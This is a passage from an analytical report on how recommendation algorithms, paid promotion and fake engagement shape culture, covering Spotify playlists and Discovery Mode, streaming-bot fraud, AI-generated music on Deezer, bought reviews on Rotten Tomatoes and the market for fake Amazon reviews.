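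In *Are algorithms making us boring*, Read objects that the coffee shops and Iceland holidays in *Filterworld* belong to a small, well-off class and tell us little about mass culture. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2024) argues that blaming "The Algorithm" is what the platforms' bosses want, because it accepts their account of how powerful their software is.

The evidence is mixed on Chayka's claim that algorithms make people more alike. Purchases at the retailer became more concentrated, but Spotify's podcast listeners became less like one another, and Netflix's current system spreads viewing much more widely than a list of hits would. A human editor's home page is more uniform than these systems' recommendations, because every reader sees the same articles in the same order.

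The claim that each person's range narrows has better support. When the algorithm filled the fourth position on the German news site, the concentration of a reader's clicks across topics in that position, measured by the Herfindahl index, rose by 6%. The effect grew with repeated visits and was larger for readers who already had narrow interests. The WeChat results suggest the opposite, perhaps because that study compared software with friends, and an editor who has to serve everyone mixes topics more than one person's friends do. The two studies also measured different things, so a reader could open more articles on new topics and still concentrate on a favourite one.

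Neither study shows whether people become passive. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues come closer in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (2025). They asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. Some people saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order chosen by ChatGPT, and some in an order ChatGPT tailored to them using a summary of their past conversations with it. The order barely affected how varied or mainstream their selections were. The selections did change when AI agents chose for people.

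This suggests that people can overrule a ranking when they have time and a short list. Participants had to pick at least ten items and could scroll through all 150. Someone who opens Netflix in the evening faces about 7,000 titles and may watch something from the top row, or nothing.

None of these experiments measures whether culture is becoming simpler or less challenging, which may be Chayka's most important claim. The closest evidence is the laboratory market in which popularity counts discouraged people from making original images. The usual measures of diversity would miss a shift toward simpler culture, since plays could spread over more songs while the songs came to sound alike. Culture would then be both less shared and more uniform, although Reason mocks Chayka for regretting both.

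### Human judgement as data

The software in these comparisons learned from people. The joke predictions came from other people's reactions to the jokes. The German algorithm used readers' clicks to rank articles that journalists had written and editors had selected. WeChat's staff devised the 60 topics the platform uses to classify articles. Amazon's star rating, once a simple average, now comes from a machine-learning model that weights each rating by criteria such as how recent it is and whether Amazon can confirm that the reviewer bought the product.

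Human judgements can therefore remain essential as data even when they are no longer considered individually. A critic who dislikes a popular novel can explain why, and readers can decide whether the reasons apply to them. If the same critic gives the novel one star on Amazon, the explanation may go unread. In Reimers and Waldfogel's American data, the average edition had 984 ratings and the average score was about 4.4. With those figures, one more one-star rating would lower a simple average by less than four thousandths of a star.

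Editors also create some of the data that algorithms need. A story that broke five minutes ago has no clicks for the software to work from, which is known as the cold start problem. If an editor puts the story at the top of the page because it looks important, readers click on it, and the software can use those clicks to decide whom else to show it to. A site that replaced its editors with the algorithm would lose those early clicks and might not notice until the next big unexpected story.

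Data and algorithms also influence human judgement. Editors at the German site watched click figures while deciding what to publish, and people's ratings drift towards the ratings that algorithms predict. Both effects strengthen the feedback loop, but partly random recommendations, like Netflix's, can weaken it.

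## Paid placement and fake streams in music

The software that recommends songs learns from what people play, and editors still choose the songs for many of the largest playlists. A record company that wants a bigger audience can try to get its songs onto a playlist, accept lower royalties in return for more recommendations, or pay for fake plays. Some fraudsters use fake plays only to collect royalties.

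### How a song reaches a listener

Spotify listeners can search for a song or play one they have saved, but Spotify's employees and software often choose for them. Employees pick the songs for playlists such as Today's Top Hits. Software compiles charts such as the Global Top 50 from recent plays, builds personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, and decides what to play when an album ends.

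Anyone can publish a playlist, and the major record companies run some of their own. *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020) reports that at the end of 2017, Spotify's hand-picked lists had more than three quarters of all followers of the 1,000 most popular playlists, while the major companies' lists had less than 7%.

Artists can propose unreleased songs to Spotify's editors, one at a time. The editors usually try songs on smaller playlists and move the successful songs to larger ones. Spotify said in 2015 that it was "absolutely against" selling places on playlists.

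### What a place on a playlist is worth

Songs on big playlists get a lot of plays, but editors choose songs they expect to do well, so some of those plays would have happened anyway. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the effect of the playlist itself by looking at how a song's plays changed when it joined or left a list. Kane Brown's "What Ifs" joined Today's Top Hits on 5 October 2017, and its daily plays in the United States rose by about 100,000. When the editors removed it four weeks later, its daily plays fell by about the same amount.

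Aguiar and Waldfogel made the same comparison for every song that joined or left the list, using the last full day before each change and the first full day after it. On average, a place on Today's Top Hits added about 260,000 plays a day worldwide, or one for every 71 of the list's followers. Songs stayed on the list for about 75 days, so a place added 19.4 million plays in total, almost a quarter of what a typical song on the list received. They valued those plays at $77,016, based on $3.97 per thousand.

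The estimated number of plays is more reliable than their estimated dollar value. An earlier version of the study, *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, valued almost the same number of plays at between $116,000 and $163,000, which implies a much higher payment per play. The number of plays may be somewhat too high, since other playlists sometimes add a song on the same day. Songs were also already gaining plays when they joined a playlist, but that trend has little time to affect a three-day comparison.

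The Global Top 50 is a cleaner test because no editor chooses the songs. Each song usually has about 2% fewer plays than the one ranked just above it, but the 51st song has 6% fewer than the 50th. Being on the list therefore adds between 4% and 5% to a song's plays, or about 59,000 a day for the song in 50th place.

A third method used New Music Friday, a weekly list of new songs that Spotify's editors rank separately for each country. Songs in first place were over 80 percentage points more likely to reach a country's top 200 than songs in 50th place. Much of that gap came from editors putting the strongest songs at the top. Comparing the same song across countries where it had different ranks reduced the gap to just under 50 points.

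First place on the American list added about 14 million plays, worth $55,315, and fifth place added about 2.1 million. Places from 11th down had little effect. Songs left the list after a week, but the effect of a high rank was still visible 100 days later, and it was about as large for new artists.

These sums show what a playlist place would be worth to a buyer, but they aren't evidence that anyone bought one. *Playlisting favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) found that the 2017 New Music Friday rankings favoured independent labels. If the major companies had been buying places, the rankings should have favoured them. *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen) reports that the independents' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify had its own reason to promote independents, since it pays the major companies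 most of its royalties and negotiates the rates with them.

### Discovery Mode

Spotify does sell extra weight in some of its automatic recommendations, through a programme called Discovery Mode. The artist's team or label marks a song as a priority, and Spotify's software becomes more likely to recommend it. They pay nothing in advance. Instead, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the song's plays in the parts of the service that the programme covers, according to the music distributor LANDR's *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*

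Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Radio, Autoplay and personalised mixes as the parts of the service where Discovery Mode applies. Spotify doesn't charge the commission on plays elsewhere. Proton's *What is Spotify Discovery Mode* says an artist needs at least 25,000 monthly listeners to use the programme, which excludes unknown artists.

The commission applies to every play in those places, including plays the song would have got anyway. If a song gets 40,000 plays a month there at $4 per thousand, it earns $160 before the commission and $112 after it. The song then needs about 57,000 plays, 43% more, to earn $160.

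A label might accept that loss to win new fans who later play the song elsewhere at the full rate. But if most rival songs join too, they compete for the same slots, and all of them could end up with lower royalties and no extra plays. *“Dance to my Tune!” Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that the programme leads Spotify to promote the cheapest songs and leaves listeners with a worse mix. The model explains why Spotify would have an incentive to promote those songs, but it doesn't measure how much listening has changed.

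Critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play a record. In the complaint *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), a subscriber calls Discovery Mode pay-for-play in "a modern, algorithmic form" and alleges that Spotify presented recommendations as personal when commercial deals had influenced them.

Spotify (2021) had already defended the programme in a letter to two members of Congress, calling it an optional marketing tool like any paid campaign. Rolling Stone India reported that Spotify responded to the lawsuit by saying Discovery Mode "doesn't buy plays", doesn't affect editorial playlists, and is clearly disclosed in the app and on its website. That makes it more open than classic payola, but a general notice doesn't tell listeners which song is playing because of the programme. Capolongo asked the court to make Spotify disclose when paid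 promotion influences a recommendation.

Capolongo said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept getting recommendations for Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. This is weak evidence of paid influence, because popularity bias, which pushes even people with unusual tastes towards hits, could produce the same recommendations without payment.

No court has ruled on whether Discovery Mode deceives listeners. On 30 April 2026, Judge John Koeltl sent Capolongo's case to private arbitration because she had accepted Spotify's terms of use. He also permanently dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other users. She was seeking about $5 to $21 for herself, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*.

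In June 2026, Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026) invited other Spotify users to sign up with the law firm for claims of $500 or more. Texas may get further than Capolongo, because its attorney general isn't bound by a subscriber's agreement. Eight days before Koeltl's ruling, he demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about undisclosed payments for promotion. The law firm Benesch notes that the state may not need to prove that anyone intended to deceive or that listeners relied on what they were told.

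### Cheap music on mood playlists

Royalty costs may also influence the playlists that people put on in the background. In January 2025, the journalist Liz Pelly described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content in *Harper's Magazine* and in her book *Mood Machine*. Citing former employees and internal messages, she reported that production companies supplied Spotify with instrumental tracks on cheaper terms, often under invented artist names. Spotify staff worked to get the tracks onto playlists for activities such as concentrating, sleeping or having dinner. Pelly wrote that by 2023 these tracks made up nearly all of more than 150 playlists, including Deep Focus.

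Spotify denied it had encouraged staff to add the tracks. When similar stories appeared in 2017, it said it had never created fake artists, and that it owned no music and paid royalties on every track. The stories and Spotify's response can both be partly true, since Spotify could pay royalties on a track and still save money by choosing it over a more expensive one.

If Pelly is right, the programme changed what real people heard, because someone who presses play on Deep Focus usually accepts whatever comes next. Many listeners may not have minded, since they wanted a mood rather than a particular musician. The musicians whose tracks would otherwise have filled those playlists had more to lose. Her reporting doesn't show what share of all listening such tracks account for.

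### Michael Smith's bots

Streaming services generally put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to plays. If a month's pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 250 million times, an artist with a million plays earns $4,000. If a fraudster adds five million fake plays of his own songs, he collects about $19,600 even if nobody hears them. The other musicians all earn less, and the artist's share falls to about $3,920.

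From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, from North Carolina, created thousands of accounts on streaming services and used automated programs, or bots, to play his own songs on them around the clock. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that he ran up to 10,000 accounts at a time. The bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If all 10,000 accounts were running, each played about 270 songs a day, or more than 13 hours of three-minute tracks. At the rate Aguiar and Waldfogel used, that month would have earned about $321,000.

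Smith needed many songs because the services would have noticed one unknown track with millions of plays. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he used AI to make hundreds of thousands. Spread over 200,000 tracks, 80.9 million plays is about 400 each. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, describes the same method as a general trend, in which fraudsters play each AI-generated song just a few thousand times.

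Federal prosecutors charged Smith in 2024, in what they called the first criminal case over AI-assisted streaming fraud. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). On 6 October 2026, Judge Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, but the music industry welcomed the sentence as a deterrent (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

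### AI-generated songs on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music, because it has used its own detection software since early 2025. In August 2025, Deezer told Michigan Public (2025) that it was receiving nearly 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of all uploads. By January 2026 the figure was 60,000, or 39%. In October 2026, Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

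AI-generated songs account for between 1% and 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If the 85% figure is right, plays of AI-generated songs by real people make up less than half a percent of all Deezer streams.

The same figures imply that most fake streams are of music that wasn't generated by AI. Fake plays of AI-generated songs make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, which is at most a third of the 8% that are fake.

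Deezer does not pay royalties on the fake plays it catches, so these percentages don't show how much money musicians lose. Musicians lose money when a service misses fake plays, as several services did for years with Smith's.

Real people may listen to AI-generated songs more on other streaming services than on Deezer, which keeps the tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners mostly have to find them on their own. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

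A person needs only one AI-generated track in a large collection to count toward the 57%, so the figure depends heavily on how often the software mistakes a human's song for a machine's. If it did so once in every 1,000 songs, about 63% of people with 1,000 human-made songs would appear to have an AI-generated one. At one mistake in 10,000, only about 10% would. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

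Even if the 57% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how the songs got there. People may have saved them from recommendations, copied someone else's playlist, or chosen them knowingly. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI-generated songs from a real one, so many people who saved an AI-generated song probably didn't know it was one.

### Whether fake plays change what people hear

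Fake plays reliably take money from musicians, but the evidence that they change what real people listen to is much weaker. Smith's fraud depended on nobody noticing his songs. With a few hundred plays each, the songs would not have reached a chart and probably had very few real listeners.

Software that learns from plays might still have picked up his songs, but collaborative filtering recommends what similar listeners have played. If bots play only their owner's songs, the software can link those songs to each other but has little basis for recommending them to a Beyoncé fan. To reach that fan, the bots would also have to play a lot of Beyoncé, which would send royalties to other people.

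Someone who buys fake plays to make a real artist look popular, by contrast, wants people to notice. The false download counts in the Music Lab experiments attracted real downloads, and the Global Top 50 result suggests that a high enough play count can attract real plays on Spotify. But buying a place on that chart would be expensive. The song in 50th place averaged about 1.24 million plays a day in 2017. A song with a million real plays a day would have needed roughly 240,000 fake ones every day to take its place, and would have gained about 59,000 extra real ones. Reaching a smaller national chart would take fewer fake plays but would also bring fewer real ones.

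In November 2025, the rapper RBX sued Spotify for ignoring what he said were billions of fake plays of Drake's songs. A federal judge in California permanently dismissed the case in October 2026, ruling that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct, according to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*. The ruling doesn't establish whether the plays were fake or whether they won Drake any real listeners.

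A better test would copy Shen and Sood's experiment with software packages. Researchers could buy plays for a random selection from a large set of new songs, then compare how many real people listened to those songs and to the others over the following months. Streaming services could run this test more easily than outsiders because they can label the fake plays, exclude them from royalty payments, and see whether their own recommendations change as a result.

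## Rotten Tomatoes: bought film reviews and what a score does to a film

On Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews, five reviews can be enough to change a small film's label from bad to good. By comparison, a fraudster would need hundreds of thousands of fake plays a day to push a song onto Spotify's global chart.

### How the Tomatometer works

The Tomatometer is the percentage of a film's reviews that are positive, counting only critics the site has approved. Staff at Rotten Tomatoes mark each review as Fresh (positive) or Rotten (negative). A film is Fresh and gets a red tomato if at least 60% of its reviews are positive; otherwise it is Rotten and gets a green splat. A higher grade, Certified Fresh, requires a score of at least 75% and at least 80 reviews for a film in wide release, or 40 for a smaller one.

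The percentage leaves out how much each critic liked the film. As Stat Significant's *Is Rotten Tomatoes Still Reliable?* points out, a lukewarm three stars out of five counts the same as a rave. A film that gets three stars from all ten of its critics scores 100%, while a film that gets five stars from seven critics and two stars from three scores 70%, even though its average is higher (4.1 stars against 3.0). Every review also has the same weight, whether it runs in a national newspaper or a small newsletter.

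The site's audience score, the Popcornmeter, works in a similar way, but it counts a rating as positive only from 3.5 stars up. A three-star rating can therefore raise a film's critic score but lower its audience score.

### *Ophelia* and Bunker 15

In 2018 the publicity company Bunker 15 began working on *Ophelia*, a retelling of *Hamlet* starring Daisy Ridley that had no American distributor. Six of the film's first 13 reviews were positive, which gave it a score of 46%. Five more positive reviews would have raised the score to 61% (11 of 18), above the 60% needed for a Fresh rating. Removing three of the seven negative reviews would have raised it to exactly 60% (six of ten).

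According to the journalist Lane Brown's *The Decomposition of Rotten Tomatoes* (New York/Vulture, 2023), Rotten Tomatoes added eight reviews of *Ophelia* between October 2018 and January 2019, seven of them positive. That brought the film to 13 positive reviews out of 21, or 62%. Most of the eight came from critics who had reviewed at least one other Bunker 15 film. A month later, IFC Films announced that it would release *Ophelia* in the United States.

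Bunker 15 recruits little-known, often self-published critics whose reviews count towards the Tomatometer. Several said the company paid them $50 or more per review, and critics typically didn't disclose the payments. Rotten Tomatoes prohibits reviewing for money.

One of the company's employees wrote in an email that critics were free to write what they liked, but that the "super nice ones" often agreed to put a bad review on a smaller blog that Rotten Tomatoes doesn't track. A critic who had written a negative review of *Ophelia* said the company lobbied them to change it. An employee offered to get the verdict changed on Rotten Tomatoes if the critic could make the review just barely positive.

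The magazine also found a negative review of *Ophelia* that Rotten Tomatoes hadn't counted, though it had counted the same writer's positive reviews of other Bunker 15 films. With that review included, 13 of the film's 22 reviews, or 59%, would have been positive, and the film would still have been Rotten.

The investigation doesn't establish which of the eight critics, if any, took money for *Ophelia*, and the company didn't demand praise in its emails. TheWrap therefore went further than the evidence when it summarised the story as a firm paying for positive reviews of the film. The emails describe something closer to review suppression, because every critic could give an honest opinion but only the favourable ones reached the score.

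Bunker 15's founder, Daniel Harlow, denied that the company buys reviews to skew the score. He said it had thousands of writers on its list and that only "a small handful" let filmmakers pay for a review. After the magazine asked about the company, Rotten Tomatoes removed several Bunker 15 films from the site and warned the critics who had reviewed them.

A score like this may matter most to people in the film business. One executive at an independent distributor told the magazine that their original business plan ruled out films scoring below 80. If other distributors think the same way, a few reviews could decide whether audiences get to see a film. IFC announced its deal soon after *Ophelia* turned Fresh, but the investigation doesn't show that the score influenced the deal.

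Rotten Tomatoes also loosened its entry rules for critics in 2018 and has since approved more than 1,000 new ones, for a total of about 3,500 in 2023. The average score of wide releases rose from the low 50s in 2016 to 60% in 2021, and the magazine suggests that the new critics may be kinder to blockbusters. They can't be the whole explanation, because scores were already rising before the change. Quartz reported that the median score of films grossing over $2 million rose from 46.5% in 2015 to 71% in 2017.

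### Choosing which critics see a film first

Studios can raise an early score without paying anyone, by inviting sympathetic critics to the first screenings and choosing when critics may publish. In 2023, the score for *Ant-Man and the Wasp: Quantumania* started at 79% and fell into the 40s within days as more critics published reviews. The film still had the best opening weekend of the *Ant-Man* series, at $106 million, but ticket sales fell 69% in the second weekend.

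Disney first showed *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* at the Cannes festival, where 12 reviews gave it a score of 33%. The score had risen to 69% by the time of the magazine's article, but the film flopped. Publicists blame the six weeks it spent with a low score before release.

Neither case proves that scores affect ticket sales. *Quantumania*'s fans may have bought tickets before seeing any score, and its second-weekend sales may have fallen because people who had seen it told their friends not to go.

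Follows found in *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?* that reviews published long before a film's release tend to be more favourable than later ones. Studios seem to let critics publish early when they expect praise, so careful readers could learn something from a review's timing. In August 2024, Rotten Tomatoes changed the number of reviews a film needs before a score appears, which had been as low as five (Rotten Tomatoes, 2024).

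### Influence and prediction

Films that critics like tend to earn more. This could be because good reviews persuade people to buy tickets, which researchers call the influence effect, or because critics and audiences like the same films, which they call the prediction effect. In the second case, a good review can predict a hit even if nobody reads it.

UC Davis described a 2023 study that identified Rotten Tomatoes critics whose praise before a film's release signalled a flop and whose criticism signalled a success. Their reviews can help predict sales, but presumably not because audiences read them and do the opposite.

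Reinstein and Snyder (2005), in *The Influence of Expert Reviews on Consumer Demand for Experience Goods*, separated the influence of reviews from their ability to predict a film's success. They used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts of the American television critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert, whose show aired on Saturday morning in most places. The critics reviewed about 80% of the study's 609 films during the opening weekend, in time to affect its takings, and the rest afterwards. Any link between the late reviews and opening takings must therefore be prediction. Subtracting it from the link for the weekend reviews leaves the influence.

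This works only if the films' quality didn't affect which ones the critics reviewed late. Ebert told the researchers that reviews were usually late because the show had no room or the critics had a backlog. The data mostly fit that account, since late reviews were more common when many films came out at once.

The table shows roughly how much more a film with two thumbs up earned in its opening weekend than a film with two thumbs down, after adjusting for things like the number of screens and another critic's rating. I added the other two columns to get the middle one.

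| | Reviewed too late to matter | Reviewed on opening weekend | Difference: influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | +4% | +29% | +25% |
| Wider releases | +35% | +31% | −4% |
| Narrower releases | −15% | +22% | +37% |
| Dramas | −42% | +23% | +65% |
| Action films | +14% | +22% | +8% |
| Comedies | +72% | +35% | −37% |

Reinstein and Snyder conclude that critics influence audiences for dramas and smaller releases but not for big ones, because people already know a lot about an action film from its advertising. The margins of error are wide, though, and the 25% estimate for all films together could be anything from slightly below zero to more than 50%.

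The middle column is also similar for every kind of film. Nearly all the variation comes from the few films the critics reviewed late. The study had 198 dramas, so if the overall proportions hold, the critics reviewed about 40 of them late and gave only about eight of those two thumbs up. The 65% depends heavily on how those few films did.

A study by Boatwright and colleagues also found that critics matter more for niche films, where audiences have less information from other sources, according to Pacific Standard's *Critics’ Input Colors Consumer Choices*.

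Reinstein and Snyder also found that a good review raised a film's takings over its whole run, rather than just bringing people in earlier. The extra money seemed to come from rival films showing that weekend, although this estimate is imprecise. If it is right, critics affect which film people see more than whether they go to the cinema, much as recommendations do at Netflix.

### Films that critics don't get to see

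Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, a practice called a cold opening. In theory this shouldn't help them. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50. Audiences who understood this would expect a hidden film to be about a 25, so a studio with a 40 would do better to show it to critics. If studios then hid only films below 25, audiences would expect about a 12, and a studio with a 20 would want reviews too. The same reasoning applies until studios hide only the very worst films.

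In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films. They found that opening a film cold, without showing it to critics first, was associated with 10% to 30% higher takings in the United States. Some moviegoers apparently don't realise that missing reviews are a bad sign.

An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which used a smaller sample, found that critics eventually gave the hidden films an average of 25 out of 100, compared with 48 for all films. Fans on the film website IMDb rated them 0.4 points out of ten lower than similar films with the same critic scores. This is consistent with viewers expecting too much and being disappointed.

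If hiding a bad film from critics is so profitable, studios should do it often, but they did it with only 7% of the films in the draft's sample. Brown and colleagues attribute this to studios overestimating how shrewd their audiences are. Studios may also hide the films whose fans would turn up anyway, in which case secrecy is less profitable than it seems. The researchers accept that this kind of selection may play a role.

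Evidence from cold openings suggests that bad reviews hurt wide releases, but Reinstein and Snyder found no influence from Siskel and Ebert's reviews on such films. The draft's proposed explanation is that Siskel and Ebert were only two critics, and most others had already published by Saturday morning, whereas a cold opening delays every review.

### What a red tomato is worth

Critics like a film that scores 59% on the Tomatometer about as much as one that scores 60%, but the first gets a green splat and the second a red tomato. If the label sells tickets, box office revenue should jump at 60%. Nishijima, Rodrigues and Souza (2022), in *Is Rotten Tomatoes killing the movie industry?*, looked for a jump among 1,239 films released widely in the United States between 1999 and 2019 and found no evidence that the ratings affected revenue.

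In a 2026 personal project on GitHub, grantbw4 repeated the test on 621 films released since the pandemic. The preferred estimate is that a red tomato raises opening takings by 6%, but the margin of error, from a fall of 36% to a rise of 77%, is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Even a precise result would show only the effect of the Fresh or Rotten label. Someone who looks at the number will hardly distinguish 59% from 60%, but may well prefer 85% to 35%, and this test can't detect that preference. The Ringer (2020) found that higher scores do go with higher profits, especially at the extremes, after adjusting for budget and genre. This is a correlation, so it reflects both how well scores predict profits and how much they influence them.

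The test also provides little evidence about the films that bought reviews are most likely to help. Nishijima and colleagues studied wide releases, while Bunker 15 works mainly on the small films audiences know least about, which go to video on demand with little other promotion.

Researchers disagree about whether critics or ordinary viewers now have more influence on moviegoing. *Is Everybody an Expert?* found that critics' ratings affected it much more than users' ratings, including for wide releases. *Motion picture reviews as determinants of box office revenue* (Comiran, Kaltcheva and Patino, 2025) compared the years before and after the pandemic and described a shift in influence from experts towards audiences. If this is right, the audience score is becoming more valuable to manipulate than the critics' score.

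### Review bombing and verified ratings

Review bombing is a sudden, coordinated surge of ratings, usually negative, from people who want to change a product's reputation. Many of them may not have used the product. If 1,000 viewers rate a film and 80% of the ratings are positive, 1,000 negative ratings cut the score to 40%. If the film's defenders respond with 1,000 positive ratings, the score rises to 60%, but two thirds of the ratings now come from the attackers and defenders.

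Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo documented a fight like this over the video game *The Last of Us Part II* in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021). Ideological low ratings provoked a wave of positive ones from people trying to repair the score. They argue that it is a mistake to treat such attacks purely as misinformation. A website could fact-check a claim that a game keeps crashing, but not an objection to its politics, which is a value judgement.

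Websites can try to detect the attacks from what people write. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) used software to tell review-bombed games from games that players simply disliked. The software was right 88% of the time, judged by the study's own criteria for which games had been attacked. A website that deleted ratings on this basis would sometimes remove real complaints.

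Rotten Tomatoes began checking who was rating films after trolls coordinated to lower the audience scores of films led by women, such as *Captain Marvel*, before they opened. Since May 2019, where the site can verify ticket purchases, the main audience score for a cinema film has counted only verified buyers. Readers can click to see a second score that includes everybody.

*Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes* (Aguiar, 2026) examines how critics and the public rate films with mostly male and mostly female casts. In a summary of the research, Aguiar (2025) reported that unverified users still penalise films led by women, while verified users show no such bias compared with critics. This is the best evidence that verification works, but it doesn't show that the ticket requirement changed anyone's opinion, because people who resent such films may not buy tickets.

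Limiting ratings to ticket buyers also favours films with devoted fans. Two days before the American release of *The Flash* in 2023, advertisements cited its audience score of 95%, which had fallen to 83% by September. The documentary *Melania* holds the record for the widest gap between critic and audience scores, at 6% and 99%, according to a Hollywood Reporter article that grantbw4 cites. Probably few people who expected to dislike it paid to see it.

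Verification makes an attack expensive. At $10 a ticket, 1,000 hostile ratings would cost $10,000, and part of that money would go to the studio under attack. Verification is a weaker defence against a studio that buys tickets to praise its own film, since the studio would get some of its money back. Rotten Tomatoes also has a conflict of interest through its ownership. In 2023 its main owner was Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, shares a parent company with Universal Pictures, and offers the easiest way to get a rating verified.

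## Amazon: the market in fake product reviews and its effect on buyers

Amazon labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product on the site. The label should exclude people who have never owned the product, but sellers get around it by asking people to buy and review the product, then refunding them.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), the marketing researchers Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 products whose sellers bought fake reviews. He's *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023) contains a longer account of the study.

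### How a seller buys a review

Sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, which are easy to find by searching for "Amazon Review". In 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members, and sellers posted about 568 requests a day in each one. Many people probably belonged to several groups, so adding up the members would overstate the market's size. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

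A typical deal went like this:

1. The seller posts a photo of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews", and an interested member gets in touch by private message.
2. The seller sends the member some search words. A direct link would make the scheme easier for Amazon to detect.
3. The member searches for the product on Amazon and pays the full price.
4. The member posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos or a video.
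5. The seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee.

Sellers also offered a commission, averaging $6.24, on about 15% of products. They recruited only people in the United States who had reviewed products before. Many reviewers never used the product or even opened the box. AI can now write the reviews, but someone still has to buy the product for a review to get the "Verified Purchase" label.

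Amazon's own programme, Vine, gives reviewers free products. They keep the product whatever they write, and their reviews disclose that it was free. In the Facebook groups, reviewers get a refund only if they give five stars.

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still recruiting reviewers on Facebook. It also describes specialised websites that organise people or bots to post reviews. Businesses also buy reviews on Google Maps.

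### What a fake review costs the seller

Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, in a category where Amazon keeps 8% of the price. The seller receives $23, then pays $27.37 to refund the reviewer, including tax and PayPal's fee. With the $15 production cost, the seller loses $19.37 on the review. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the loss if the review brings in three extra sales.

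If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37 and an ordinary sale earns only $3, so the seller needs about eight extra sales to recover the cost of the review. When two products have the same price, fake reviews are therefore a better investment for the one that is cheaper to make, which will often be the worse product.

This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, whether by Amazon or under the law. But He and colleagues didn't see Amazon ban sellers for buying reviews, remove their products or push those products down the search results.

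### Following 1,500 products

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the Facebook groups and picked posts roughly at random. They used the seller's search words to find each product on Amazon and recorded when the seller started and stopped asking for reviews. The researchers then collected each product's reviews, price and search position every day, and its sales rank twice a week.

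The products came from many categories, and the most common type, humidifiers, made up only about 1% of them. Almost none came from well-known brands. The researchers traced the sellers of about 70% of the products through trademark records, and 84% of those were in China.

When these sellers first asked for reviews, their products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same search results, so most sellers weren't trying to rescue a bad reputation. Most of the products weren't new either, as only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. However, some sellers may have bought reviews before the researchers started watching, which would have raised their ratings.

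The median campaign to recruit fake reviewers lasted six days. When one began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week almost doubled. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks, but products kept most of their gain in search ranking for at least two months after the seller stopped recruiting.

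The fake reviews may not have caused the whole rise in sales. Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. Sales had usually been falling before the review campaign, and some products might have recovered without it. The reviewers' own purchases also counted as sales.

### The purge of March 2020

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers the researchers had seen buying reviews, compared with 23% for other products. But the deleted reviews had been up for a median of 53 days and an average of more than 100, so most sellers had finished their campaigns long before Amazon acted.

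In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual and did so without the normal delay. The sellers of 78 products tried to buy reviews like the others, but they started recruiting reviewers around that time and their review counts barely rose.

He and colleagues used these products as the comparison group. They matched them with similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times, which left 48 products in the comparison group and 987 in the other group. They then compared sales ranks. A product's rank is its position among the best sellers in its category, so a lower number is better.

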